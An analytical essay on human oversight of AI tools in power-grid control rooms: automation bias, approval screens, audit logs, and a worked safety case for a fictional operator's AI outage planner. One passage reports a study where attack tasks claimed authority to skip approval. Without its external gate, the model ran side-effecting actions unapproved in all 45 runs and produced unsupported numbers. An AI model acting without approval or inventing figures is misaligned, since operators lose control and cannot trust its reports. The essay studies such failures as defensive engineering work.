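Human reviewers make the final decision on outages at CAISO, and PJM's staff expected an operator to verify every load-shedding plan that their software produced. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations also says that the operator should have the final input, and it gives advice on human factors, meaning how people perceive, decide and make mistakes at work. An operator with the final say can still approve a bad plan. Operator approval makes the grid safer only when the operator has, or can get, information that the software lacks, and has time to act on it.

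### What an operator can contribute

An operator may know things that nobody has entered in the network model. A crew may have reported that morning that a breaker is slow to open, or that a grass fire is moving towards a line. An AI planner that reads only outage forms would treat the breaker and the line as fully available.

Operators can also check the state of equipment by phone. In August 2003, MISO's staff learned only by calling PJM that a line their model showed in service had tripped. Such a call counts as independent physical verification if the person who answers has separate measurements or has looked at the equipment, but it adds little if both people are reading the same file.

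Third, an operator has the authority to refuse a plan, cancel an outage or order load shedding, and someone has to answer for a decision to cut off customers. But this authority helps little if the operator doesn't see the danger, as in the 2003 blackout, when nobody cut demand around Cleveland and Akron while it might still have helped.

Experience is also a poor substitute for a power-flow calculation. In 2006, the dispatchers at Landesbergen relied on experience to judge the effect of their busbar change and got the direction of the effect wrong. Operators should therefore approve a recommendation after the N-1 calculation, never in place of it.

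### Time and routine

For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud during two sessions in the control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of Germany's. As real time approaches, forecasts become more certain, but operators have less time to decide. An operator who approves a plan the day before can compare several alternatives but doesn't know which forecast will hold. During an unplanned outage, the operator knows what has happened but may have to take the first plan that works.

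TenneT's operators give switching instructions by telephone, and each can coordinate with a limited number of colleagues at once. An AI tool that finds ten remedies in a minute won't speed up those calls.

At the planning stage, human approval is difficult because there are so many requests to review. Genie reads 500 or more next-day requests at CAISO, and a person who spent one minute on each would need over eight hours. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer handles 50 a day, the reviewer will see a wrong one about once every 20 working days. Each correct one will give the reviewer a little more reason to think checking is unnecessary.

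### Over-reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites simulated flying experiments by Skitka and colleagues with automated aids that were very reliable but not perfect. People using the aids missed 55% of the events that the aids failed to flag, and followed wrong instructions from the aids almost every time. They did worse than people with no aid. The same article cites reviews that found a much smaller effect, in which wrong AI advice made users 26% more likely to decide incorrectly.

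Grid operators may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. When experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Researchers disagree about how time pressure affects the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that the effect may depend on the task.

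The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. If "approve" takes one click in a control room and "reject" opens a form with six fields, operators will probably approve more bad plans.

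Direct evidence from power-system operators is thin. The best recent study tested GridOptions, a TenneT tool that proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time in the control room, on 11 small tasks:

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
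|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

The operators could clearly use the tool, since four needed no help and nobody failed a task. But the researchers picked two of the three operators in the lower rows because they had done so well on the tasks, and a workload of zero suggests a quiet session. More importantly, the tool never gave poor advice, so the results don't show whether the operators would have noticed if it had. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it in a later study.

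Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked on a comparison that would help, in which operators solve contingency problems with and without a neural network's recommendations, as described in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) explain how to measure trust and workload in such sessions in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, but their findings came from a single pilot participant.

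A system operator could run its own test on a training simulator. Staff would decide on each plan unaided, then see the AI's recommendation, which would sometimes be deliberately wrong, and decide again. The test would measure how often staff changed a correct decision to a wrong one. A safety case that counts human approval as a safeguard should include that rate for the people who will do the approving.

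### Lost skill and shared screens

People who rarely do a task without help get worse at it. In a Wharton study, also cited in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, students who practised with generative AI did better during practice but 17% worse in exams taken without it than students who had never used it. Control-room staff are trained adults with years of experience, so this figure doesn't apply directly to them. But NERC has suggested that AI could let less experienced operators do senior work, and those operators would have the least knowledge for checking its recommendations. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in utilities' use of AI. Regular simulator shifts without the tool would preserve some skill but would take staff time.

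The operator's display can be an even bigger weakness, because it often uses the same data as the AI's advice. Suppose the AI passes 2% of unsafe plans and an operator working alone would pass 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.2% of unsafe plans get past both. But if all the AI's mistakes come from wrong switch positions that also appear on the operator's screen, the operator has no reason to object, and the figure stays near 2%. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators trusted their outdated screens over correct telephone warnings.

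### Approval that software cannot skip

A language model may ignore an instruction to ask for permission. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) therefore puts the approval step outside the model. Its control-room assistant can only request one of nine permitted tools, and an ordinary program checks each request before anything runs. If the tool has side effects, the program holds the request and shows the operator a prompt with a single-use approval token. The token works only for that user, session and tool, with those exact settings, and expires after five minutes by default. An approval to simulate the loss of one line therefore can't be reused for another.

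The program also fills in the value, unit and time of each result, which the model refers to by a label. If the model writes a number of its own, the program withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results.

Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant on 118 tasks, five times each, with a 35-bus model of the Greek transmission grid. Some tasks were attacks, such as a message claiming the authority to skip approval. In all 590 runs, actions with side effects ran only after approval, and every number in the results came from the tools. The rules also held in 1,416 runs across four language models. When the researchers removed the checking program, the same model acted without waiting for approval in all 45 runs that needed it, and only 39% of its answers had properly supported numbers. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for a whole answer.

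This is strong evidence that the gate works, but a script played the operator and approved the proposals. The three gated actions were also mild. One simulated line outages, the other two started forecasts, and none could open a breaker. In three of 60 runs, the model proposed one line outage when the request was for two. The gate held these proposals as designed, but a human operator would have had to notice the missing line.

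The model also chose the wrong data or settings in 11 of 310 runs. It sometimes fetched a generation forecast instead of a demand forecast, and three times it ran the power flow for the wrong hour. The resulting figures were real, but they weren't the ones requested. Each answer names its variable and time, so an attentive operator could catch the mistake, and Mylonas and colleagues plan to study whether operators do. The simulation was also crude. It divided the total demand equally among the grid's 20 loads, so a voltage on the screen could match the solver's output and still be far from the real voltage.

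eGridGPT, from the US laboratory formerly called NREL, is an earlier design for the same setting. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, combine a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. Mylonas and colleagues compared published designs and found that eGridGPT's includes validation by simulation and by a person, but no mandatory gate that blocks an unapproved action. Choi and colleagues call testing and human oversight crucial. The contributions they list are a survey of uses, the design and an analysis of the challenges, with no trial by operators among them.

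### What an approval screen should show

Suppose an AI tool proposes a new evening dispatch for the triangle of 200 MW lines, where A supplies 240 MW to C. An operator should be able to see all of this without opening another window:

| Item | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | From 6 to 9 p.m., C generates 60 MW and A drops to 180 MW | Wrong equipment or hour |
| Binding contingency and margin | Losing A–C puts 180 MW on lines rated at 200 MW, a margin of 20 MW | A plan that barely passes |
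| Source and age of data | Line flows metered 40 seconds ago; status of B–C entered by hand three days ago | An old or unconfirmed record |
| Solver result | AC power flow solved for all four single failures, with no violations | A skipped or failed calculation |
| Alternative | 40 MW at C costs $600 an hour less but leaves no margin | A poor trade-off |
| Effect of doing nothing | Losing A–C would put 240 MW on the same lines | False urgency, or a real need to act |

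The binding contingency is the failure that leaves the smallest margin. A green tick would look the same whether that margin was 20 MW or zero. The third row is the most useful in this example because it gives the operator a reason to call the owner of B–C before approving.

The solver row needs care because, if a calculation fails, software that counts violations may find none and display a zero. The assistant built by Mylonas and colleagues reports the result as unavailable in such cases, and it marks missing measurements as missing instead of replacing them with zeros.

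GridOptions covers the last two rows fairly well. It first shows which lines would overload under the default plan, then offers alternatives with evidence for and against each. Its developers chose this over a single recommendation to accept or reject, partly to discourage over-reliance. A separate view shows the exact switching actions, but some operators skipped it because they already knew the actions. That is reasonable for experts, but an unusual switching step would appear only in that view. An approval screen should put the exact actions beside the approve button.

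More information also takes longer to read. For a five-minute decision, the screen could show one line per item and put anything old, unconfirmed or close to a limit at the top.

### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

After a bad outage, investigators need to work out whether the AI misread the request, the solver had wrong data, or the operator overruled a correct warning. The log should therefore keep:

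- the request and every document or measurement that the AI read, with times
- the versions of the AI model, its instructions and the network model
- each tool call with its settings and raw result, including blocked and failed calls
- the screen as the operator saw it
- who approved, changed or refused the plan, when, and for what reason
- the instruction that staff actually gave and the grid's response.

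The assistant tested by Mylonas and colleagues records tool calls, blocked requests, approvals and raw results, and the researchers judged every run from that record rather than from the model's own account. But where staff give switching instructions by telephone, as at TenneT, the software does not capture the raw results, so someone has to link the call recording to the approval.

Many companies seem far from this. The expert whom Wilden quoted in October 2026 thought that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards, though this was one person's judgement. In Grant Thornton's *Energy insights* (2026), a survey by a firm that sells audit and advisory services, only 17% of energy leaders said their organisations were ready for an independent audit of AI governance, and 74% said that controls existed but the evidence for them was fragmented.

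The reasons for a recommendation are the hardest part to recover, because a language model's written explanation may not match what produced its answer. Investigators would learn more by rerunning the saved version of the model on the saved inputs with one record changed, but they can do that only if the log still exists. An April outage at CAISO may begin with a request the previous July, so a company that kept logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could delete the log of the first review before the crew starts work.

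Logs can also show whether approval has become a formality. If a reviewer accepts 400 plans in a row at four seconds each, a safety case should not count that reviewer as a check.

### When events outrun people

In some emergencies, any action that waits for approval will come too late. Turkey's grid collapsed 12 seconds after the first line tripped in 2015. In Spain, the peninsula's grid began to fall out of step with Europe's 22 seconds after the transformer trip near Granada, which left staff too little time to connect more reactors by hand. Equipment that connected reactors automatically at a set voltage might have helped. Grids already rely on such automatic action, including relays that clear faults in a fraction of a second and load shedding at low frequency.

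Engineers set the trigger and response of a remedial action scheme in advance, so they can simulate it against the whole contingency list and test the equipment before relying on it. NERC's PRC-012 standard requires a reliability coordinator to review each new scheme before it enters service, and requires periodic evaluations and functional tests afterwards. Supporters of autonomous AI can fairly cite these schemes as a precedent, but an AI agent that devises a new response to each emergency leaves engineers with no particular response to study beforehand.

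Even tested schemes can do harm in conditions their designers did not expect, as happened in 2011 when one cut San Diego's northern supply route.

Operators can gain much of the speed by approving a response before they need it. In a design by Koster and colleagues, an operator adopts a set of staged plans during the day, and the software reruns its studies as forecasts change and alerts the operator when a plan's limits no longer hold. A system operator could extend this to fast action. After a dynamic study of the response, staff might approve a rule that raises generation at C by 40 MW if line A–C trips before 9 p.m. The rule would expire at 9 p.m., and software would disarm it earlier and alert the operator if the grid moved outside the conditions in the study.

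## A worked safety case for an AI outage planner

Northmoor, an invented system operator, wants to use an AI planner for outages. It receives 40 outage requests a day. The planner reads each request and proposes dates for the work and any dispatch changes the outage needs, such as extra generation at the far end of the line. Ordinary software then runs the security studies, and an engineer approves or rejects the plan. All figures for Northmoor and its planner are illustrative, and a real operator would have to measure its own.

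### The top claim

> When Northmoor's engineers act on the planner's proposals for outages of a single line or transformer at 230 kV or below, fewer than 1 plan in 10,000 ends in an unsafe approval. This applies only to requests made at least seven days ahead, and only if every plan passes the full security study and an engineer approves it.

The case excludes work on remedial action schemes, outages that affect a nuclear plant, and days when a storm has put Northmoor into emergency operation. The planner can read the network model and the outage system but cannot change them, and it cannot send instructions to a power plant or open a breaker. Northmoor would need a new safety case if it gave the planner any of those powers.

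Northmoor handles 14,600 requests a year, so the claim allows about 1.5 unsafe approvals a year. Most of these would leave the grid unable to withstand one particular failure, and would cause damage only if that failure happened during the outage. The next-day study or the real-time contingency analysis might catch the problem first. The safety case does not rely on either check, because both use much of the same data as the planner.

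A planner that refused every request would also satisfy the top claim, so Northmoor needs a second limit, on false rejections. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite wildfire detector that must find 95% of the active fires in its images and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Northmoor could require the planner to reject no more safe plans than its engineers do now. But it would first have to measure how often they do, and their present performance may not be a good standard. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the existing systems in such comparisons were often never formally certified.

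### Five supporting claims

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the lower claims in a safety case should together guarantee the one above. Northmoor uses five lower claims, each with a named owner who has to withdraw the claim if its evidence fails.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater | Independent check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner reads the request correctly | 3,000 past requests that two engineers also read | The request names the wrong equipment | The equipment's owner confirms the details from site drawings | Outage coordination manager |
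| The data are current | Age of each input; field audits of the network model | The planner and the security study share a wrong record | A new measurement or field report for each record that could change the result | Network model manager |
| Every hour passes the security studies | Logged AC results for every hour and contingency; voltage and dynamic studies | The contingency list omits an important failure | A neighbouring operator's study, with its own list and relay settings | Head of operations planning |
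| The field work matches the plan | 500 switching orders compared with the approved plans | Someone changes the time or scope after approval | Measured flows after switching; the crew's voltage test | Control-room shift manager |
| Staff can work without the planner | Monthly drills | Staff numbers or skills have declined | An unannounced shutdown of the planner on a busy day | Director of operations |

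For the first claim, the test requests should include planted contradictions between the form and its free-text notes. The request itself can also be wrong, even if the planner reads it correctly. An engineer who compares the planner's summary with the form would miss that error, so someone who works for the equipment's owner has to confirm the details from a separate source.

Northmoor can't confirm every record in its network model before every outage. It can find the records that could change the result by changing the nearby switch positions and ratings one at a time and rerunning the security study. If a change turns a pass into a failure, someone has to confirm that record. In the triangle with 100 MW of demand at both B and C, this would pick out the status of line B–C, which could not be determined from the meters. Testing 30 records for the most heavily loaded hour would take about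 45 minutes on one processor, even on a grid the size of Europe's. The method can still miss a combination of two wrong records, or equipment that is missing from the model.

The third claim depends on what Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, a simpler and well-tested component that checks the output of a complicated one. They recommend guards where a result is hard to produce but easy to check. Outage planning fits this description because finding good dates for hundreds of competing jobs is difficult, but studying one proposed plan takes minutes. Northmoor's software runs the whole contingency list, so it does not need a sampling method such as Audited Selective Verification. It also runs the same studies on the planner's dispatch changes and rejects any plan for which the solver finds no solution.

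Northmoor's software suspends an approval as soon as anyone alters the plan, because a late change like E.ON Netz's in 2006 would invalidate the fourth claim.

The fifth claim is easy to neglect while the planner works well. Suppose a manual review takes 25 minutes, so a day's 40 requests take about 17 hours of staff time. Three engineers who each spend six hours a day on reviews can keep up. If Northmoor has cut the team to one, that person can review only 14 requests a day, and the backlog grows by 26 a day. Postponing the unreviewed requests could leave faulty equipment in service, so the drills should also test whether staff choose the right outages to study first.

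An attacker who could alter both the planner and the security software would defeat most of these claims at once, so the case also needs evidence that different people control access to the two systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby want whoever writes a safety case to refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Northmoor cannot fully refute the second defeater, because some wrong records will get past any audit, so it has to estimate how much risk those records add.

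### How many trials it takes

If Northmoor tests n representative plans and finds no unsafe approvals, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 plans without a failure, which is just over two years of requests. One unsafe approval among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and Northmoor would then need about 47,000 plans in total.

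Those plans also have to resemble the ones the planner will handle later. If 5% of requests involve several overlapping outages, a run of 30,000 plans includes only 1,500 such cases. A perfect record on those 1,500 shows only that their failure rate is below 1 in 500. The trials should also be independent. If 200 plans in one month all depend on the same line rating, and that rating is wrong, they are closer to one trial than to 200.

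Northmoor also needs to determine whether each of the 30,000 plans was safe. It can do this with field audits, but they are expensive. It can't rely on the security study, because the study is part of what the trial is testing.

### What one shared record does to the numbers

Northmoor could instead test the planner and the security study separately and combine the results. Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe plan 1 time in 100, and the security study misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe plans. If the two fail independently, 1 plan in 100,000 is both unsafe and approved, which is a tenth of the target rate.

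Now suppose that 5% of the planner's errors come from data that the security study also uses, and that the study misses all of these. The rate is

> a × [s + (1 − s) × m]

where a is the planner's rate of unsafe proposals, s is the share of them that come from shared data, and m is the rate at which the study misses the others. With these figures, it is 0.01 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001], or about 1 in 2,000. This common-cause failure makes unsafe approvals about 50 times as frequent, and Northmoor would have about seven a year.

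| Situation | Unsafe approvals |
|---|---|
| No shared errors | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% shared | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5% shared, and the security study misses a tenth as many of the other errors | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5% shared, and the planner makes half as many errors | 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% shared | 1 in 9,100 |
| 5% shared, and field checks catch nine in ten of the shared errors | 1 in 17,000 |

A better solver would help very little here, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the data. A better AI model helps in proportion to the errors it avoids. Of the improvements in the table, only the field checks meet the target.

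The 5% figure is uncertain. If Northmoor replays 10,000 past requests, it might find 100 unsafe proposals and trace five of them to shared records. The 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 1.6% to 11.3%. Without field checks, the rate of unsafe approvals could be from 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 900. The true share may be higher still, because Northmoor can recognise a wrong record only if someone later corrected it.

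The field checks are easier to test. Northmoor can plant wrong records in a copy of its data and see whether staff find them by following the normal procedure. If staff found all of 30 planted errors, the result would support a catch rate of at least 90%, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

The calculation does not count the engineer's approval as a safeguard. Northmoor could include it after a simulator test shows how often its own engineers reject bad plans that have passed the security study.

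Northmoor should not go further and combine all five claims into a single percentage for confidence in the whole case. NASA (2016) examined methods for doing this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. Northmoor's formula only estimates how often one kind of error gets through, and every quantity in it can be measured.

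### From past days to live advice

*Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xie, 2026) reports that studies of AI in power systems still rely heavily on offline accuracy and a limited set of simulations. Northmoor therefore releases the planner in stages and, before seeing any results, sets the conditions for moving to the next stage.

The first test replays the 10,000 past requests, including those from days with storms and equipment failures. The planner has to receive the data as they stood at the time, including errors that people later corrected, because the test would otherwise leave out the shared errors that matter most. Replay is quick and inexpensive, but it cannot show how the planner's choices would have changed the following days. If the planner moves a line outage from Tuesday to Thursday, the grid will be different for every later request that week.

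In the next stage, silent running, the planner works on live requests while Northmoor's engineers make their own decisions without seeing its proposals. This can expose problems that don't appear in replay, such as late data. Where the two plans differ, another engineer judges them without knowing which came from the planner. Six months of silent running covers about 7,200 plans, so even a perfect record would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,400.

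In the third stage, engineers see the planner's advice on low-consequence outages, where a further failure would cut off few customers and the crew could return the line to service within 30 minutes. For a random tenth of these plans, engineers do a full review by hand and decide before they see the planner's proposal. Northmoor then adds one type of outage at a time. Each type needs its own evidence, because engineers could infer little from a good record on quiet rural lines about how the planner would handle two overlapping outages near a city.

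### When to withdraw the planner

A safety case needs evidence that stays up to date after release. Lee and colleagues describe safety performance indicators, which are live measurements that show whether a claim still holds. Northmoor could use them to decide when to suspend the planner:

- An unsafe approval reaches the switching stage. Northmoor stops using the planner everywhere until it knows the cause.
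- The security study rejects 12 or more plans out of 500. At the expected rate of 1 in 100, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.
- Staff find a wrong record that both the planner and the study have used. Northmoor suspends the planner in that area until someone has audited the neighbouring records.
- The state estimator fails or its data become too old. The planner stops making proposals until the data recover.
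- Staff fail a fallback drill. Northmoor limits the number of requests the planner handles to what staff could manage without it.

Any shift manager can suspend the planner without asking permission. Restarting it requires the owner of the affected claim and a reviewer from outside the project. Managers will sometimes suspend a planner that was working properly, but this usually only slows reviews for a few days.

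Habli and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in aviation, where a monitor switches from an AI component to a simpler one when performance drops. They warn that the AI's performance can be hard to judge during operation, because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Northmoor gets part of the answer within minutes, when the security study passes or fails, but it may not learn about a misread request until a crew arrives at the wrong line.

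### What a model update invalidates

Many AI products depend on a language model that another company maintains. Lee and colleagues warn that users may not control or even know about changes to such a model, and that these changes invalidate evidence from the earlier version. Changes to the instructions, the document search or the tools around the model can also alter its behaviour.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still stands |
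|---|---|---|
| New language model or instructions | Reading tests, the planner's error rate, the share of errors from shared data, silent running | Solver tests and audits of the network model |
| New solver | Security-study tests and the rate of missed errors | Reading tests |
| New data centre or power plant | Contingency list, dynamic studies, replay for that area | Reading tests for other areas |
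| Smaller planning team | Fallback drills and tests of the engineers' reviews | Solver tests |

If the vendor updates the model every three months, Northmoor sees only about 3,600 plans from each version. Even if none of them failed, that would only support a failure rate below 1 in 1,200. Northmoor could never show a rate below 1 in 10,000 by counting trials of the whole process, because each update would restart the count.

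The safety case can remain valid after model updates if it relies mainly on the checks. With the field checks in place, the top claim holds as long as no more than about 1 in 60 proposals is unsafe, and a replay of 10,000 requests is large enough to test whether a new model meets that limit. The replay should include recent requests that the vendor has never had, in case the new model was trained on the old ones. Silent running could then be shorter than it was for the first version, unless the replay showed new kinds of error or a larger share of errors from shared data.

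Northmoor's contract should let it keep using the old version of the planner while it tests the new one. Without that right, it has to suspend the planner after every update.

### What existing frameworks supply

A system operator writing a safety case for an AI outage planner can draw on three frameworks. They cover different parts of the work, and none includes a finished case for such a planner.

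EPRI's *SAFERai.power* is a programme to develop shared evidence templates and assessment tools for AI in the power industry. Its central document is the AI System Risk File, which records what a system is for, where its data came from, how it performed in tests, and which changes require a new assessment. EPRI separates the vendor's evidence from the user's, because a sound product can still be unsafe on a particular grid. For example, Northmoor's vendor could supply the reading tests, but only Northmoor could audit its own network model.

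T&D World reports that more than 25 organisations, including NERC, PJM and MISO, have joined the programme as founding members. EPRI plans to publish templates for safety and reliability cases 13 to 18 months into the programme and the complete toolkit in 2028.

Idaho National Laboratory's Cognito, which is available now, helps a company choose an AI use and prepare for it. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) takes the user through five steps, from identifying a business problem to choosing safeguards. Its running example is a utility that wanted AI to improve planned outages at its power plants. Through the exercise, the utility found that its data were scattered across several systems and that its agreements did not allow the ChatGPT-based design it had in mind. It fixed both problems before writing any code.

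Cognito's questions about manual override, safe fallback states and tests of model updates would be useful to Northmoor, but Northmoor should interpret the workbook's risk ratings carefully. The catalogue rates software that schedules maintenance and optimises switching sequences as "low" consequence, since people have time to review the plans. It rates outage management software for storms as "high", partly because a wrong switching sequence could damage equipment or endanger staff. The low rating therefore depends on effective human review, so Northmoor cannot cite it as evidence that its own review works.

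The scoring has a similar weakness. Users score nine kinds of harm from 0 to 5 and add the scores. A total of 15 or less counts as low risk, so a tool could score 5 each for safety, loss of service and outage length and still count as low risk if it scored 0 for everything else. Northmoor should require the deeper analysis when a tool scores high in any of those categories.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, from Habli and colleagues at the University of York, provides a structure for a safety case. An ethical argument sits at the top, supported by an argument about the whole system and then by arguments about the AI models in it. The ethical argument covers who bears the risk, which Northmoor's five claims leave out. A planner could meet its overall target by repeatedly placing risky outages in the same rural district, whose customers would get little of the benefit.

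The paper also shows how to connect a physical danger to a model's design. A system for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in drug dose in 35% of cases, while doctors made them in 3%. After the researchers added a penalty for such changes and adjusted the model's inputs, the system's figure fell to 8%. Northmoor's vendor could penalise large, sudden dispatch changes in the same way, although the result would still need checking in the security studies.

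| Framework | What it supplies | What Northmoor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI's SAFERai.power | Lists of evidence for vendor and user, and triggers for reassessment | The case templates, once published, and results from its own grid |
| Jones and colleagues' Cognito | Questions for choosing a use, rating its consequences and selecting safeguards | An argument that the safeguards are good enough |
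| Habli and colleagues' BIG argument | A structure that links ethics, the whole system and the model | Evidence from the grid, and a worked example from a control room |

Northmoor could reasonably use Cognito to decide whether to start, the BIG argument to organise its claims, and EPRI's templates, as they are published, to collect the evidence.

### The risk of writing the answer first

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers.

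The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his list of common failings, which includes cases written to give the desired answer, audits that cover only the process, and too little input from the people who operate the equipment.

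Northmoor's managers could easily repeat these mistakes by concluding, after a year without a blackout, that the planner is safe. At a rate of 1 unsafe approval in 2,000, the planner would have made about seven unsafe approvals that year. The grid would probably have survived them all because no equipment it depended on happened to fail during those outages.

Commercial pressure can push in the same direction. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, the online version of the workbook, suggests using its first report to justify AI investment and its full report to seek funding approval. These are ordinary uses for a planning document, but a team that needs the report to win funding has a reason to play down the defeaters. Different people should therefore write the safety case.

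Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, affects even honest authors. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it among safety researcher Nancy Leveson's main criticisms. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without it.

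Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, find the concern about confirmation bias credible but reject other objections, such as the idea that people write safety cases only at the end of development. They are right that the method doesn't require this, but a later paper that Habli co-wrote found much the same fault in recent work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

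In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify a finished model at the point of release. They compare this with aviation, where engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. They warn that the frontier AI approach could lead to "paper safety", in which documents merely confirm a decision.

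They would fix this by managing risk from the start of development until the system is retired. Developers keep a hazard log, a running record of each danger and what they have done about it. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Northmoor buys a finished model, so it cannot change how it was trained. But before signing the contract, it can write down the top claim, the defeaters and the conditions for withdrawal, and decide how the planner will connect to its other systems.

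Haddon-Cave proposed a different remedy, renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. A new name would probably have changed little by itself, since a team can fill in a risk case as mechanically as a safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a more practical answer, recommending counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. Northmoor could pay an outside engineer to argue that the planner will cause an unsafe approval within a year, and give the engineer full access to the logs and permission to plant errors in a test copy of the data. Without the field checks, about seven unsafe approvals would be expected a year, so the engineer would easily make the case. With them, the expected number is a little under one a year, which still gives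 the engineer better than even odds of being right. The director of operations would then have to accept that risk in writing, pay for more checks, or keep the planner out of use.

None of this proves that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real AI systems, and Northmoor could contribute one by publishing its defeaters, error rates and the number of times it suspended the planner. Other operators could then check whether the problems that occurred were predicted in the safety case.
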